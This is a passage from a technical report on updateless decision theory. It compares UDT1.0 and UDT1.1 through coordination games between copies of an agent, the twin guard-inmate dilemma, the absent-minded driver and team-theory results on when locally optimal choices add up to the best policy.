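With independent coins and a way to communicate, the copies could do much better. Another commenter suggests a method from distributed computing. Each copy tosses a coin ten times, writes the results as a binary number and sends it to the other. The copy with the smaller number takes A and the other takes B. They resort to a single coin toss only if the numbers are equal, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Exchanging the numbers gives the copies different observations, so their shared policy can assign a different action to each.

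## Is the fault in the method or in what the agent believes about its copies?

A UDT1.0 agent uses M, its "mathematical intuition", to work out what its answer to one observation implies about its answer to another. Dai left open how M should do this. So when Dai's two numbered copies both take A and win nothing, the fault could lie in choosing one action at a time or in a poor M.

In Dai's game, M only has to supply two numbers to a copy that sees "1". Let a be the probability that the other copy takes A if this one takes A, and b the probability that the other copy takes A if this one takes B. Each copy gets $10 when they differ, so

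value of A = 10(1 − a), and value of B = 10b.

The agent takes A if a + b is less than 1, and B if it is greater. Dai considered copies that always match (a = 1, b = 0) and copies that always differ (a = 0, b = 1). In both cases a + b is 1, so A and B tie.

### Three ways to work out what follows from an action

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies decision theories by whether they update and, separately, by how they calculate the results of an option. Evidential theories condition on the option, causal theories intervene in a causal model, and functional theories intervene in a model that also contains logical links. The method of calculation matters even among theories that don't update. In an example where the agent must cooperate or defect, updateless evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, while updateless causal decision theory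 recommends defecting.

UDT1.0 could use conditioning, intervention or proof search. Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, prefers to read it as the proof search described earlier. In Dai's game, that search can prove nothing useful about a single letter, so a and b remain unknown and UDT1.0 recommends neither letter. UDT1.1 looks for theorems about whole policies instead, and can easily prove that "A on 1, B on 2" earns each copy $10.

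The intervention reading comes from functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a graph with a separate node for its decision function's output on each observation. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the node for its own observation to that action, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. This is why, in transparent Newcomb's problem, the agent's probability of two-boxing when it sees an empty box stayed the same whichever action it considered for a full one.

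If neither copy's node depends on the other's in Dai's game, then a = b. Each copy treats the other's choice as fixed but uncertain, and takes the letter it thinks the other is less likely to take. The copies win if the agent expects copy 1 to take A and copy 2 to take B, because both will do so, but they lose if it expects each copy to take A, because both will then take B.

Conditioning keeps whatever correlation the agent believes in. The agent asks how likely the other copy is to take A, given that its own algorithm returns A on "1", so a and b can differ. But if its beliefs treat the two letters alike, then b = 1 − a, and both actions are worth 10(1 − a). Dai's tie therefore arises at any strength of correlation, including none.

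The readings differ further in the variant of the game that pays each copy $12 for "A on 1, B on 2" and $10 for the reverse.

| How the agent works out the consequences | Dai's game | The $12 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for proofs | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Intervenes, and thinks the other copy equally likely to take A or B | Tie at $5 | Each gets $12 |
| Conditions, and expects the copies to match | Tie at $0 | Tie at $0 |
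| Conditions, and expects the copies to differ | Tie at $10 | Each gets $12 |

In the second row, a copy that sees "1" values A at half of $12 and B at half of $10, so it takes A. A copy that sees "2" makes the same calculation with the letters swapped and takes B. A proof search still fails on this variant, but an agent that intervenes can solve it by assuming only that its copy is equally likely to choose A or B.

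Intervention and conditioning both have gaps. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given, and say that working out its logical links from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They say some functional decision theorists hope to replace intervention with conditioning on logical facts. But nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences, such as "my algorithm returns B" when it actually returns A.

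### Can better beliefs win Dai's game?

Changing what an agent believes can sometimes have the same effect as changing its decision theory. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes a case in which Dorothea must either cooperate with or defect against Theodora, who simulates her N times. Dorothea reasons causally, but she thinks she may be one of the simulations, in which case her choice affects what Theodora does. If N is large enough, this reasoning supports only the policy of cooperating for certain, which also has the highest prior expected utility.

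McAllister made a similar case for UDT1.0 in the discussion below McAllister's own post, *UDT agents as deontologists*. Suppose M implies that copy 2 will take B whatever copy 1 does, and that copy 1 will take A whatever copy 2 does. On seeing "1", the agent values A at $10 and B at nothing. On seeing "2", it values B at $10 and A at nothing. The copies take different letters, so at least one possible UDT1.0 agent wins Dai's game. McAllister concluded that nobody needs UDT1.1 to find such an agent.

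Nesov called this cheating. A suitable M can make a UDT1.0 agent take any action in any game, including the worst one, so finding an M that leads to a win proves little. McAllister had chosen the winning actions first and then written an M to produce them.

McAllister responded with three conditions on M, none of which mentions winning:

- M is certain of what would follow from each action.
- The agent gets the payoff that M led it to expect.
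- If someone changed one copy's action and left the other copy alone, the result would be the one M gave for that action.

A copy that sees "1" can be certain of four different things about copy 2.

| What copy 1 believes about copy 2 | Result |
|---|---|
| It takes B regardless | Copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B, and they win |
| It takes A regardless | Copy 1 takes B, copy 2 takes A, and they win |
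| It takes the same letter as copy 1 | Ruled out, because copy 1 expects $0 but would get $10 |
| It takes the opposite letter to copy 1 | Ruled out, because changing copy 1's letter alone would not change copy 2's |

The conditions require each copy to treat the other's answer as fixed, as in the intervention reading, and to be right about that answer. This rules out the two beliefs that Dai considered and leaves only the two that lead to a win.

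Nesov was still not satisfied. Two versions of M remain, one for each winning arrangement, and nothing in the game favours either, so Nesov saw no grounds for the agent to be certain of one of them. M is also meant to be a general algorithm for estimating consequences in any game, so a builder can't pick its output for this game in particular. McAllister suggested that the agent's builder could choose between the two versions alphabetically, but wasn't optimistic that this would work in general.

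Nesov's objection seems right. A builder who picks one of the two versions of M is deciding what *both* copies will do, so the builder, rather than the agent, is choosing the policy. Nesov thought it was clear how an agent could coordinate its copies by deciding before it observed anything, but far from clear how a copy that had seen one number could control a copy that had seen the other.

Nesov allowed that M might know something that tilts the balance slightly, and that this might be enough. Even a very small tilt can be enough. Suppose an agent that conditions assigns these probabilities to the four outcomes.

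| Copy 1 takes | Copy 2 takes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26% |
| B | A | 24% |
| A | A | 25% |
| B | B | 25% |

On seeing "1", the agent values A at 10 × 0.26/0.51, or about $5.10, and B at 10 × 0.24/0.49, or about $4.90, so it takes A. On seeing "2", the values are swapped, so it takes B, and the copies win.

But a tilt towards one letter does harm. If the agent assigns a probability of 30% to both copies taking A, 20% to both taking B, and 25% to each of the winning arrangements, then A is worth about $4.55 and B about $5.56 on either number. So both copies take B and get nothing. The agent needs a reason to favour one winning arrangement over the other, and UDT1.0 doesn't supply one.

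Accurate beliefs are not enough in other games either. In the $10-or-$20 question, an agent whose M assigns probability 1 to its answering "$10" on both faces will answer that way. It gets the $10 it expected, and if someone changed one of its answers, it would get nothing, as M implied. This M is accurate and meets all three of McAllister's conditions, but the agent misses the $20 because it never considers changing both answers together.

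An agent that expected its two answers to match would get the $20, but that belief is one of the two that produce a useless tie in Dai's game. Believing that the answers will differ makes both answers worth nothing in the $10-or-$20 question. So an agent can't use the same rule everywhere for how its copies' answers are related. To guarantee the best result in both games, M would have to imply a different relationship in each, and finding the right one takes much the same work as comparing the policies.

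### Slepnev's two button games

Demski saw UDT1.1 as a way of selecting a Nash equilibrium, while Slepnev thought it simply repaired the way UDT1.0 handles observations. Slepnev offered two games to show that the ability to select an equilibrium and the need for UDT1.1 don't always occur together.

The first is the earlier game in which Alice and Bob each get $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. It has two equilibria in which the players don't randomize, so the better one has to be selected. But because Alice and Bob have the same observation, UDT1.0 agents can choose button 2 and get $200 each without considering whole policies.

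Demski agreed that UDT1.0 could plausibly solve this game, but only by assuming a particular correlation between the players' actions. Nobody had proposed a mechanism that would make an agent believe in such correlations systematically, so Demski thought a guarantee would still need UDT1.1. The concern is reasonable if M is left open. An agent that treated the other player's choice as fixed would press button 2 only if it thought the other player more than one-third likely to do so. If it thought the probability was lower, it would press button 1, and two such agents would get $100 each.

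This can't happen to an agent that intervenes on its decision function and knows that the other player is a copy with the same observation. The two copies share a node, so setting it to "button 2" changes what both do.

In the second game, an experimenter separately tells Alice and Bob which button to press, and their instructions may differ. Both get $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Slepnev says that this game has only one equilibrium but that UDT1.0 can't reach it. A copy told to press button 1 can't prove that it gets $500 if everyone told to press button 1 complies, because the other copy may have received a different instruction.

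Demski asked why this was a problem. The payoffs support his view that obeying looks better unless the agent thinks its obedience makes the other copy less likely to obey.

| | Other copy obeys | Other copy disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| This copy obeys | $500 | $100 |
| This copy disobeys | $100 | $0 |

Obeying earns $400 more if the other copy obeys and $100 more if it doesn't. An agent that holds the other copy's action fixed will therefore obey, whatever it expects the other to do. A correlation between the copies' actions can't make disobeying better either, because an obedient copy gets at least $100 and a disobedient one gets at most $100. The two options tie only if the agent is certain that the other copy will do the opposite of what the agent does.

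The second game therefore defeats only the proof-based one of the three readings, and it doesn't defeat every kind of proof search. A copy told to press button 1 can prove that it gets *at least* $100 if everyone with that instruction complies, and *at most* $100 if they all disobey. An agent that accepted bounds instead of exact amounts would have enough information to choose to obey.

Slepnev replied to Demski that he used proofs to separate what is known about the two theories from what people hope they would do. He accepted that the difference between UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 might become less clear if M replaced proofs. UDT1.0 might or might not then solve more problems, and he thought the only way to find out was to formalize M.

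Demski has since worked on agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, and covers several versions of updateless decision theory. It notes that earlier research on agents that had to prove their actions would meet some criterion ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits how far a formal system can prove its own proofs reliable. Reasoning with probabilities avoids this obstacle, which is one reason not to judge UDT1.0 by its proof-based form alone.

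### Selecting an equilibrium or reaching one

Slepnev concluded from his two games that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable and has nothing to do with selecting among them. Demski argued that it does involve selection. When the copies want the same thing, a policy with the highest prior expected utility is an equilibrium, so an agent that looks for the best policy is also choosing an equilibrium.

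Other games provide better evidence than Slepnev's second one, and they support both sides. When UDT1.0 makes both of Dai's copies take A, they aren't in an equilibrium, since either could win $10 for both by switching. UDT1.1 leads them to an equilibrium, as Slepnev would expect. In the $10-or-$20 question, UDT1.0 can settle on answering "$10" twice. This is already an equilibrium, because changing one answer would lose the $10, but UDT1.1 replaces it with a better one. Policy selection can both find an equilibrium and improve on a poor one because it compares every policy, including those that differ from each other at several observations.

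Demski returned to the subject in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* and asked how two UDT agents are supposed to predict and trust each other. Most explanations of how agents reach an equilibrium have them play a game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination, until they learn what to expect.

But learning can fail when the learners are copies. Suppose Dai's two copies play repeatedly, each taking the letter that the other has taken less often, and A when there is a tie. Both start with A. Next, each expects A from the other, so both take B. The record is now even, so both take A again. They alternate like this forever, always choosing the same letter as each other. In every round after the first, each copy expects to win at least $5 on average but gets nothing.

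### The twin guard-inmate dilemma

In the same discussion, Slepnev complained that functional decision theory had dropped choosing a whole policy and gone back to UDT1.0. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a post on the same forum, gives an example of the harm this might do. Someone clones a deterministic agent and has the two copies play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One copy is randomly made the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns its role, and they can't communicate. The guard's payoff is always one higher than the inmate's would be in the same position.

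| Guard | Inmate | Guard gets | Inmate gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 6 | −5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −4 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | −1 |

The post's author argues that functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares published it, makes both copies defect. The copies have different observations, so the graph has separate nodes for the guard's choice and the inmate's. Neither node depends on the other, since a function can return one action for guards and another for inmates. An agent that finds itself the guard therefore holds the inmate's action fixed and defects, and the inmate does the same. Agents with a policy of always cooperating would do better. An agent that knew the game was coming would want to follow that policy, so functional decision theory would not recommend its own use.

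The author considers one possible solution, that both nodes depend on some earlier computation, which would explain why the copies tend to act alike. But an intervention on the guard's node cuts the arrows leading into it, so the agent still couldn't change the inmate's choice by changing its own. The author instead proposes intervening further upstream, on the policy itself.

This argument is right that the two choices are separate, but it doesn't follow that the agent defects. Defecting gives the guard 2 more if the inmate cooperates and 4 more if the inmate defects, so it is better for a guard that counts only its own payoff. But an agent that counts only the guard's payoff has *updated* on being the guard. The post's author says at one point that functional decision theory updates, but sets out to show that the problem remains even if it doesn't update.

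An agent that hasn't updated would average the payoffs over the two roles, but the post doesn't. Before the draw, the agent has an equal chance of becoming the guard or the inmate, so each policy's prior expected utility is half the guard's payoff plus half the inmate's.

| Action as guard | Action as inmate | V |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.5 |
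| Defect | Defect | −0.5 |

Suppose an agent has just learned that it is the guard and is choosing only the guard's action. If it would cooperate as the inmate, cooperating as the guard raises V from 0.5 to 3.5. If it would defect as the inmate, cooperating as the guard raises V from −0.5 to 0.5. The figures for the inmate's action are the same. Cooperating is therefore best in each role, whatever the agent would do in the other, so an updateless agent that chooses one action at a time will cooperate in both.

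The agent cooperates even though its choice as guard has no influence on its choice as inmate. Setting the guard's node to "cooperate" changes what *any* guard running this function does. Half the time, the agent is the guard and is worse off for cooperating, but the other half, it is the inmate and benefits because its twin cooperates as guard. An agent that updates on its role leaves the second case out of its calculation. The draw doesn't have to be exactly fair. With these payoffs, cooperating is best in each role, whatever the agent does in the other, as long as its chance of becoming the guard is between 40% and 60%.

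Choosing a whole policy wouldn't help an agent that updated. A guard that cared only about its own payoff would prefer the policy "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate", which gives it 6. An inmate that cared only about its own payoff would prefer "cooperate as guard, defect as inmate", which gives it 5. If each chose its preferred policy and followed it in its own role, both would defect, as Dai's two agents with different preferences do.

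The post's author later qualified the argument for a different reason. A commenter pointed to the footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to rank policies. The author accepted that this version seemed to solve the problem and added a note to the introduction limiting the criticism to the formula in the paper. Judging by the averages above, even that formula leads to cooperation, provided the agent calculates expected utility without updating on its role.

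Dai's game is a harder test for the published formula. Both copies always get the same amount, so averaging over the two numbers changes nothing, and the best letter for one copy still depends on which letter the other chooses.

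## When do the best separate choices add up to the best policy?

An agent that chooses an action for each observation separately is much like a team whose members can't confer. We can model it as a game with one player for each possible observation, who decides only what the agent does on that observation. Every player's utility is V, the prior expected utility of the policy that their choices make up. A locally optimal policy is then a Nash equilibrium, because no player can raise V by changing only their own choice. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld et al., 2023) describes the same game for a single agent that forgets what it has seen.

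The game may have equilibria that are worse than the best policy, such as tossing a fair coin on each number in Dai's game. The players may also fail to reach any equilibrium, as when both of Dai's copies take A. Separate choices are guaranteed to add up to the best policy only if the payoffs rule out both problems.

### Payoffs that add up

The simplest case is one in which V is a sum of terms that each depend on the action at one observation:

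V = c + g<sub>1</sub>(y<sub>1</sub>) + g<sub>2</sub>(y<sub>2</sub>) + … + g<sub>n</sub>(y<sub>n</sub>).

Here y<sub>1</sub> is the action on the first observation, g<sub>1</sub> is what that action contributes, and c is a constant. Changing y<sub>1</sub> affects only g<sub>1</sub>, so the best action on the first observation doesn't depend on what the agent does on the others. No policy can score more than c plus the sum of each term's largest value, and the separately chosen actions reach that total.

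Most everyday decisions have this form. If nobody predicts the agent, and its action after one observation doesn't affect what happens after another, each term is the probability of an observation multiplied by the expected utility of the action given that observation. Multiplying by a fixed probability doesn't change which action is best, so an agent that updates makes the same choices as one that doesn't. Dai's urn is an example, because the total score is the sum of the scores for the separate forecasts.

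Payoffs can also add up when a predictor is involved. In the symmetric variant of counterfactual mugging, the policy's expected payoff is the sum of two terms, one for each face of the coin. Each term is $4,950 if the agent pays on that face and zero if it refuses.

In Dai's game, by contrast, the formula for V includes the term −20pq, where p and q are the two copies' probabilities of taking A, so how much a change in p affects V depends on q.

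### An action that is best whatever the others are

The payoffs don't have to add up if each observation has a *dominant* action, meaning one that gives at least as high a V as any alternative, whatever the agent does on other observations. Replacing any policy's actions with the dominant ones, one observation at a time, never lowers V, so the policy made up of dominant actions is at least as good as any other.

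In the twin guard-inmate dilemma, cooperating as the guard adds 3 to V if the agent would also cooperate as the inmate, but only 1 if it would defect. The contributions are therefore not additive, but cooperating is better either way. The standard transparent Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor is similar, since the amount an action adds varies without changing sign.

When an agent is indifferent between two actions and one dominates the other, it should take the dominant one. Suppose an agent gets $10 if it takes A on both of two observations and nothing otherwise. A is never worse than B, but an agent that is certain it would take B on the other observation expects $0 from either action. If it breaks the tie by taking B both times, it gets nothing.

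A more serious difficulty is that dominance assumes the agent holds its other answers fixed, but an agent that conditions on its choice may believe that those answers would change with it. Suppose, in the transparent Newcomb case with 99% accuracy, that the agent expects to give the same answer whether box B is full or empty. When it sees that the box is empty, it compares one-boxing on both observations, worth $990,000, with two-boxing on both, worth $11,000. It therefore leaves the $1,000, although taking it while still one-boxing when the box is full would raise V by $10. The same belief can mislead an agent whose payoffs add up, because the agent credits one action with the value of another.

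A stricter condition ensures that an action ranks above its alternatives whatever correlation the agent believes in. Under this condition, the lowest V that the action can lead to must exceed the highest V that any alternative can lead to. Each action's value is a weighted average of V over what the agent might do elsewhere, so no choice of weights can then reverse the order. One-boxing on a full box meets this condition because its lowest V is $990,000 and the highest V for two-boxing is $11,000.

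### Smooth and concave payoffs

Economists and control theorists study similar problems in team theory, which concerns people who share a goal but have different information. In 1962, the economist Roy Radner published conditions under which a team has found the best policy if it cannot gain from small changes by its members. Yüksel and Saldi (2016) present a generalized version in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*. They write in terms of costs, and use "person-by-person optimal" for what this report calls locally optimal.

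The main conditions on the payoffs are that V is smooth, meaning it has no corners, and *concave*. Concave means that a policy halfway between two others is worth at least the average of their values, and the same holds, with a weighted average, for every other point on the line between them.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose a locally optimal policy f were worse than some other policy g. Because V is concave, moving a small part of the way from f towards g raises V. Because V is smooth, the effect of a very small move is the sum of the effects of its parts, one for each observation. At least one of those effects must be positive, so changing f at that observation alone would raise V, which contradicts f's local optimality.

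Even when V is concave, the best separate choices may not add up to the best policy if V isn't smooth. For example, if V is the smaller of two probabilities p and q, it is concave but has a corner wherever they are equal. At p = q = 0, raising only one of them leaves V unchanged, but raising both to 1 maximizes V.

Concavity gets rid of inferior equilibria, but it doesn't tell the players what to expect of each other. Suppose two copies of an agent run two depots that should together send 10 tonnes of grain to a town. Copy 1 sends x tonnes and copy 2 sends y. Transport costs x² + y², and any shortfall or excess costs the square of the difference, so

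V = −x² − y² − (10 − x − y)².

This function is smooth and concave, and its only equilibrium is for each copy to send 10/3 tonnes, which gives a V of about −33.3. But copy 1's best amount is (10 − y)/2, where y is the amount copy 2 sends. If each copy expects the other to send nothing, each sends 5 tonnes and V is −50. Each choice is the best one given what that copy believes, but together they aren't the best policy. A UDT1.0 agent therefore needs a reason to expect the other copy to send 10/3 tonnes. It wouldn't need one if it had a dominant action, which would be best whatever it expected the other copy to do.

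Concavity is also a far stronger demand when the agent chooses probabilities instead of amounts. Take two observations with two actions each, and let p and q be the probabilities of the first action. If each observation reaches only one run of the algorithm and the runs randomize independently, then

V = a + bp + cq + dpq.

If d is positive, V curves upwards as p and q rise together. If d is negative, V curves upwards as one rises and the other falls. In Dai's game, where d is −20, starting with p and q at 1/2, then raising p by s and lowering q by s, gives V = 5 + 20s². So V is concave only if d is zero, and then the payoffs add up. The same is true with more observations and actions, because V is still linear in the action probabilities at any one observation.

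For problems of this kind, adding up therefore already covers every case that concavity in the action probabilities covers. Radner's result is useful mainly where actions are quantities, such as tonnes of grain, or where V depends on a probability in a more complicated way. The second can happen when a predictor responds to the probability itself or when the agent meets the same observation more than once.

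### When the policy affects what the agent observes

In many of the puzzles, including transparent Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy affects what it observes. UDT1.01, a version of updateless decision theory proposed in 2024 for agents with limited computing power, starts from the question of which environments suit an agent that chooses one action at a time.

One candidate condition is that the environment is *locally affine*, meaning that after any history of observations, the probability of each next observation is a constant plus a weighted sum of the agent's action probabilities. Raising the probability of an action at one point then has the same effect on the chance of a given observation, whatever the agent does elsewhere.

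Such environments also take far fewer numbers to describe. Suppose there are two actions, two possible observations at each step, and four steps. The agent might have to act at any of 15 histories, so it has 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, policies that don't randomize. An unrestricted environment might need a separate probability for each policy after each history, or 491,520 numbers in total. A locally affine one needs a constant and 15 weights for each history, or 240 numbers in total.

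Any smooth environment looks locally affine if the agent considers only small changes to some default policy, just as a curve looks straight from close up. The approximation can fail for larger changes. Suppose a predictor runs the agent twice and shows it a gift only if both runs accept. If the agent accepts with probability p, it sees the gift with probability p². The tangent to this curve at p = 0.9 is 1.8p − 0.81, which gives an impossible probability of −0.81 at p = 0. A stricter definition of locally affine environments allows only those in which every policy leads to valid probabilities.

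Even genuine affine probabilities don't make the payoffs add up, as the surprise game shows. An agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster for its treasure. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is ready. The probability that the monster is ready equals the probability p that the agent fights. The chance of a fight and the chance of a prepared monster are both affine in p, but winning requires a fight *and* an unprepared monster, so the calculation multiplies them:

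V = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = −p² + 0.5p + 0.5.

This is highest at p = 1/4, where V is 9/16. Always playing safe gives 1/2, and always fighting gives nothing.

The surprise game has only one observation, so an agent that can choose probabilities doesn't need policy selection. It does if we add a second room. Suppose a coin sends the agent to a red or a blue room, each with its own monster, and each monster is ready with the probability that the agent would fight in the *other* room. If the agent fights with probability p in the red room and q in the blue room,

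V = 1/2 + p/4 + q/4 − pq.

All the probabilities in this game are still affine, but UDT1.0 needs expected utility to be affine in the action probabilities, which is the adding-up condition again. Expected utility isn't affine here, because fighting in the red room is better if q, the probability of fighting in the other room, is below 1/4 and worse if q is above it. Fighting with probability 1/4 in both rooms is locally optimal and gives 9/16, while always fighting in one room and never in the other gives 3/4. If the agent expects to play safe in whichever room it isn't in, it fights in both and gets nothing.

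### The absent-minded driver

In the surprise game, V contains p² because the agent's probability of fighting enters the calculation twice. The same happens when an agent acts twice on the same observation. The standard example is Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver (1997).

A driver must leave a motorway at the second of two exits to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. Missing both means a night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and the driver can't remember at either one whether they have already passed another. The driver therefore has only one possible observation, "at an exit", and their policy is a single probability b of continuing.

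The driver reaches home by continuing once and then exiting, which has probability b(1 − b), and reaches the motel by continuing twice, which has probability b². So

V = 4b(1 − b) + b² = 4b − 3b².

V is highest at b = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so the driver does better by randomizing. Tewolde and colleagues point out that agents who forget nothing never need to randomize in a single-player problem.

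The puzzle is whether the driver should stick to this plan on reaching an intersection. Suppose the driver reasons causally and treats the decision at the other intersection as fixed. The driver also needs a probability of being at each intersection. One way to assign these probabilities is the *self-indication assumption*, which weights each situation by the expected number of times the agent will be in it. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first intersection once and the second an average of 2/3 times, so the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5.

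Exiting is then worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If the driver continues from the first intersection, they will exit at the second with probability 1/3, so continuing from the first is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing from the second is worth 1. On average, continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two actions tie, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Continuing would be better at any lower b, and exiting would be better at any higher b.

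But a tie gives no positive reason to follow the plan either. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, objects that a driver who is certain of choosing 2/3 at the other intersection should be indifferent between all probabilities at this one. The driver should then expect to be just as indifferent at the other intersection, so it is hard to see where the certainty came from. The calculation can confirm a policy the driver already expects to follow, but it doesn't explain how the driver came to expect it. Concavity left the same gap in the depots example.

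The causal driver also values the situation at 8/5, although the plan was worth only 4/3 at the outset. An evidential driver who uses the same self-indication probabilities is worse off. This driver assumes that whatever probability it picks now applies at both intersections, and calculates

(8b − 6b²)/(1 + b),

which is highest at about b = 0.53. The driver would therefore abandon the plan on reaching an intersection, having learned nothing unexpected.

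Schwarz solves this by changing the probabilities. A "halfer" weights each complete route by its chance of happening, without giving extra weight to routes that pass more intersections. An evidential halfer's expected utility is 4b − 3b², the same as before the trip. So evidential reasoning should be paired with the halfer's probabilities, and causal reasoning with self-indication, at least if the aim is to keep to the plan.

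### Taylor's theorem

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proved a general version of the causal result for *memoryless Cartesian environments*. In such an environment, the world passes through a series of states, the agent gets an observation in each, and its policy may use only the current observation. A predictor's simulation counts as a state in which the agent acts, so the result covers Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging as well as the driver.

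Call each point at which the agent acts a *node*. A policy is stable at every node if each action it uses has the highest expected utility for a causal reasoner who applies the self-indication assumption and takes the policy for granted at all other nodes. Taylor's theorem states that a globally optimal policy is always stable at every node. The converse is false. (Taylor calls such policies locally optimal, but here that term means that no change at one *observation* helps, which is a stronger property.)

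The proof relies on very small changes to the policy. Suppose the agent shifts a tiny probability ε towards an action on some observation. The chance that this alters what it does at two nodes is of order ε², which is negligible compared with ε. The change in V is therefore almost exactly the sum of its effects at single nodes, each weighted by how often the agent expects to be there. These weights are proportional to the self-indication probabilities. So if a causal reasoner could gain by switching from one action to another, shifting a little probability from the first to the second would raise V, and the policy couldn't have been globally optimal.

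The driver's figures illustrate this. Continuing is worth 4 − 2b and exiting is worth 4b, before dividing each by 1 + b, the expected number of intersections. The difference, 4 − 6b, is the slope of V.

According to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown this for cases where all the correlation comes from exact copies. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent might think it is equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, so even a causal reasoner values one-boxing at $499,500 more.

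The 2024 paper extends the result to predictors and relatives that only resemble the agent, as long as their behaviour is a function of the agent's probabilities with a well-defined slope everywhere. If their behaviour jumps at some probability, the approach can fail. In some such cases, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities to being one copy or another will always lead a causal reasoner to accept the best policy.

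### One node, one observation or the whole policy

Changing the driver's payoffs shows how weak stability at every node can be. Suppose the first exit is now worth 1, the second 0, and staying on the motorway 2. Then

V = (1 − b) + 2b² = 1 − b + 2b².

The best policy is to continue at both intersections, which yields 2, but always exiting is also stable. A driver who always exits knows they are at the first intersection, because they would never reach the second. Exiting there yields 1, while continuing would take them to the second intersection, where they expect to exit and get 0, so they have no reason to continue.

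In fact, three policies are stable at every node, and one of them is the worst possible.

| Probability of continuing | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

UDT1.0 handles this case correctly. The driver's algorithm has one output for the observation "at an intersection", and that output determines what happens at both nodes. Returning "exit" gives 1 and returning "continue" gives 2, so the driver continues. UDT1.0 is therefore not equivalent to causal reasoning plus the self-indication assumption, because the causal reasoner can't coordinate even two runs that have the same observation.

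An agent can therefore change what it does at one node, at every node with the same observation, or across its whole policy. Tewolde and colleagues study a game in which these three levels of coordination can lead to different results. The agent chooses L, C or R each time it makes the first observation, which may happen twice, and X or Y when it makes the second. Playing L, then R, then X earns 5, playing R and then Y earns 1, and every other sequence earns nothing. If each letter stands for the probability of that action, the expected payoff is V = 5LRX + RY.

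| Policy | V | Can a change at one node help? | Can a change at one observation help? | Can a change to the whole policy help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| R, then Y | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | No | No | No |

An agent that plays C and X would need to play L once and R once to earn the 5, so changing only one of its C choices gains nothing. If it changes its probabilities for the whole observation to half L and half R, V rises to 1.25. An agent that plays R and Y can't raise V even by changing its probabilities for one whole observation. Switching to X alone loses the 1, and moving away from R alone makes the 1 less likely, so it must change its probabilities for both observations together.

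Tewolde and colleagues show that a globally optimal policy is always stable at each observation, and that a policy stable at each observation is always stable at each node. If no observation can occur twice in the same run of events, the two kinds of stability are equivalent. In Dai's game, no number appears twice in the same run, so UDT1.0 gains no advantage from treating both nodes with the same observation as one choice.

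UDT1.0 belongs at the middle level, unless its M happens to link its answers to different observations in a helpful way.

### Teams of identical agents

A driver at two intersections is much like two identical people who can't communicate. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study teams whose members share a payoff and a set of action probabilities. They prove that if no small change to the shared probabilities would raise the payoff, then no member can gain by changing alone, however large the change. Their proof, which they compare to Taylor's, uses the same idea. If one member could gain by switching to some action, all the members could shift a tiny probability towards it. Almost always, at most one of them would then act differently, so the payoff would rise.

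One of their examples is a version of Dai's game in which two driverless taxis earn more if they pick up different groups of passengers. The best shared policy is again to toss fair coins, and neither taxi can do better by changing its policy alone.

Emmons and colleagues then ask when a team could improve on a policy like this if its members made small changes together, in different directions. Setting aside games with certain kinds of ties, they find that it could do so exactly when the policy involves randomizing. In randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best shared policy they found involved randomizing in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. Many teams could therefore do better if their members could tell themselves apart.

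A policy that no small change would improve may still not be the best one. Suppose ten robots each choose a, b or c. They get 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. If they can't tell themselves apart, they should all choose a, because if each chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b only about 39% of the time. If the robots were numbered, the policy "b on 1, c on every other number" would get them more than 1. But a robot that expects the other nine to choose a will also choose a, so ten numbered robots using UDT1.0 could all choose a and get only 1.

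### How hard it is to find the best policy

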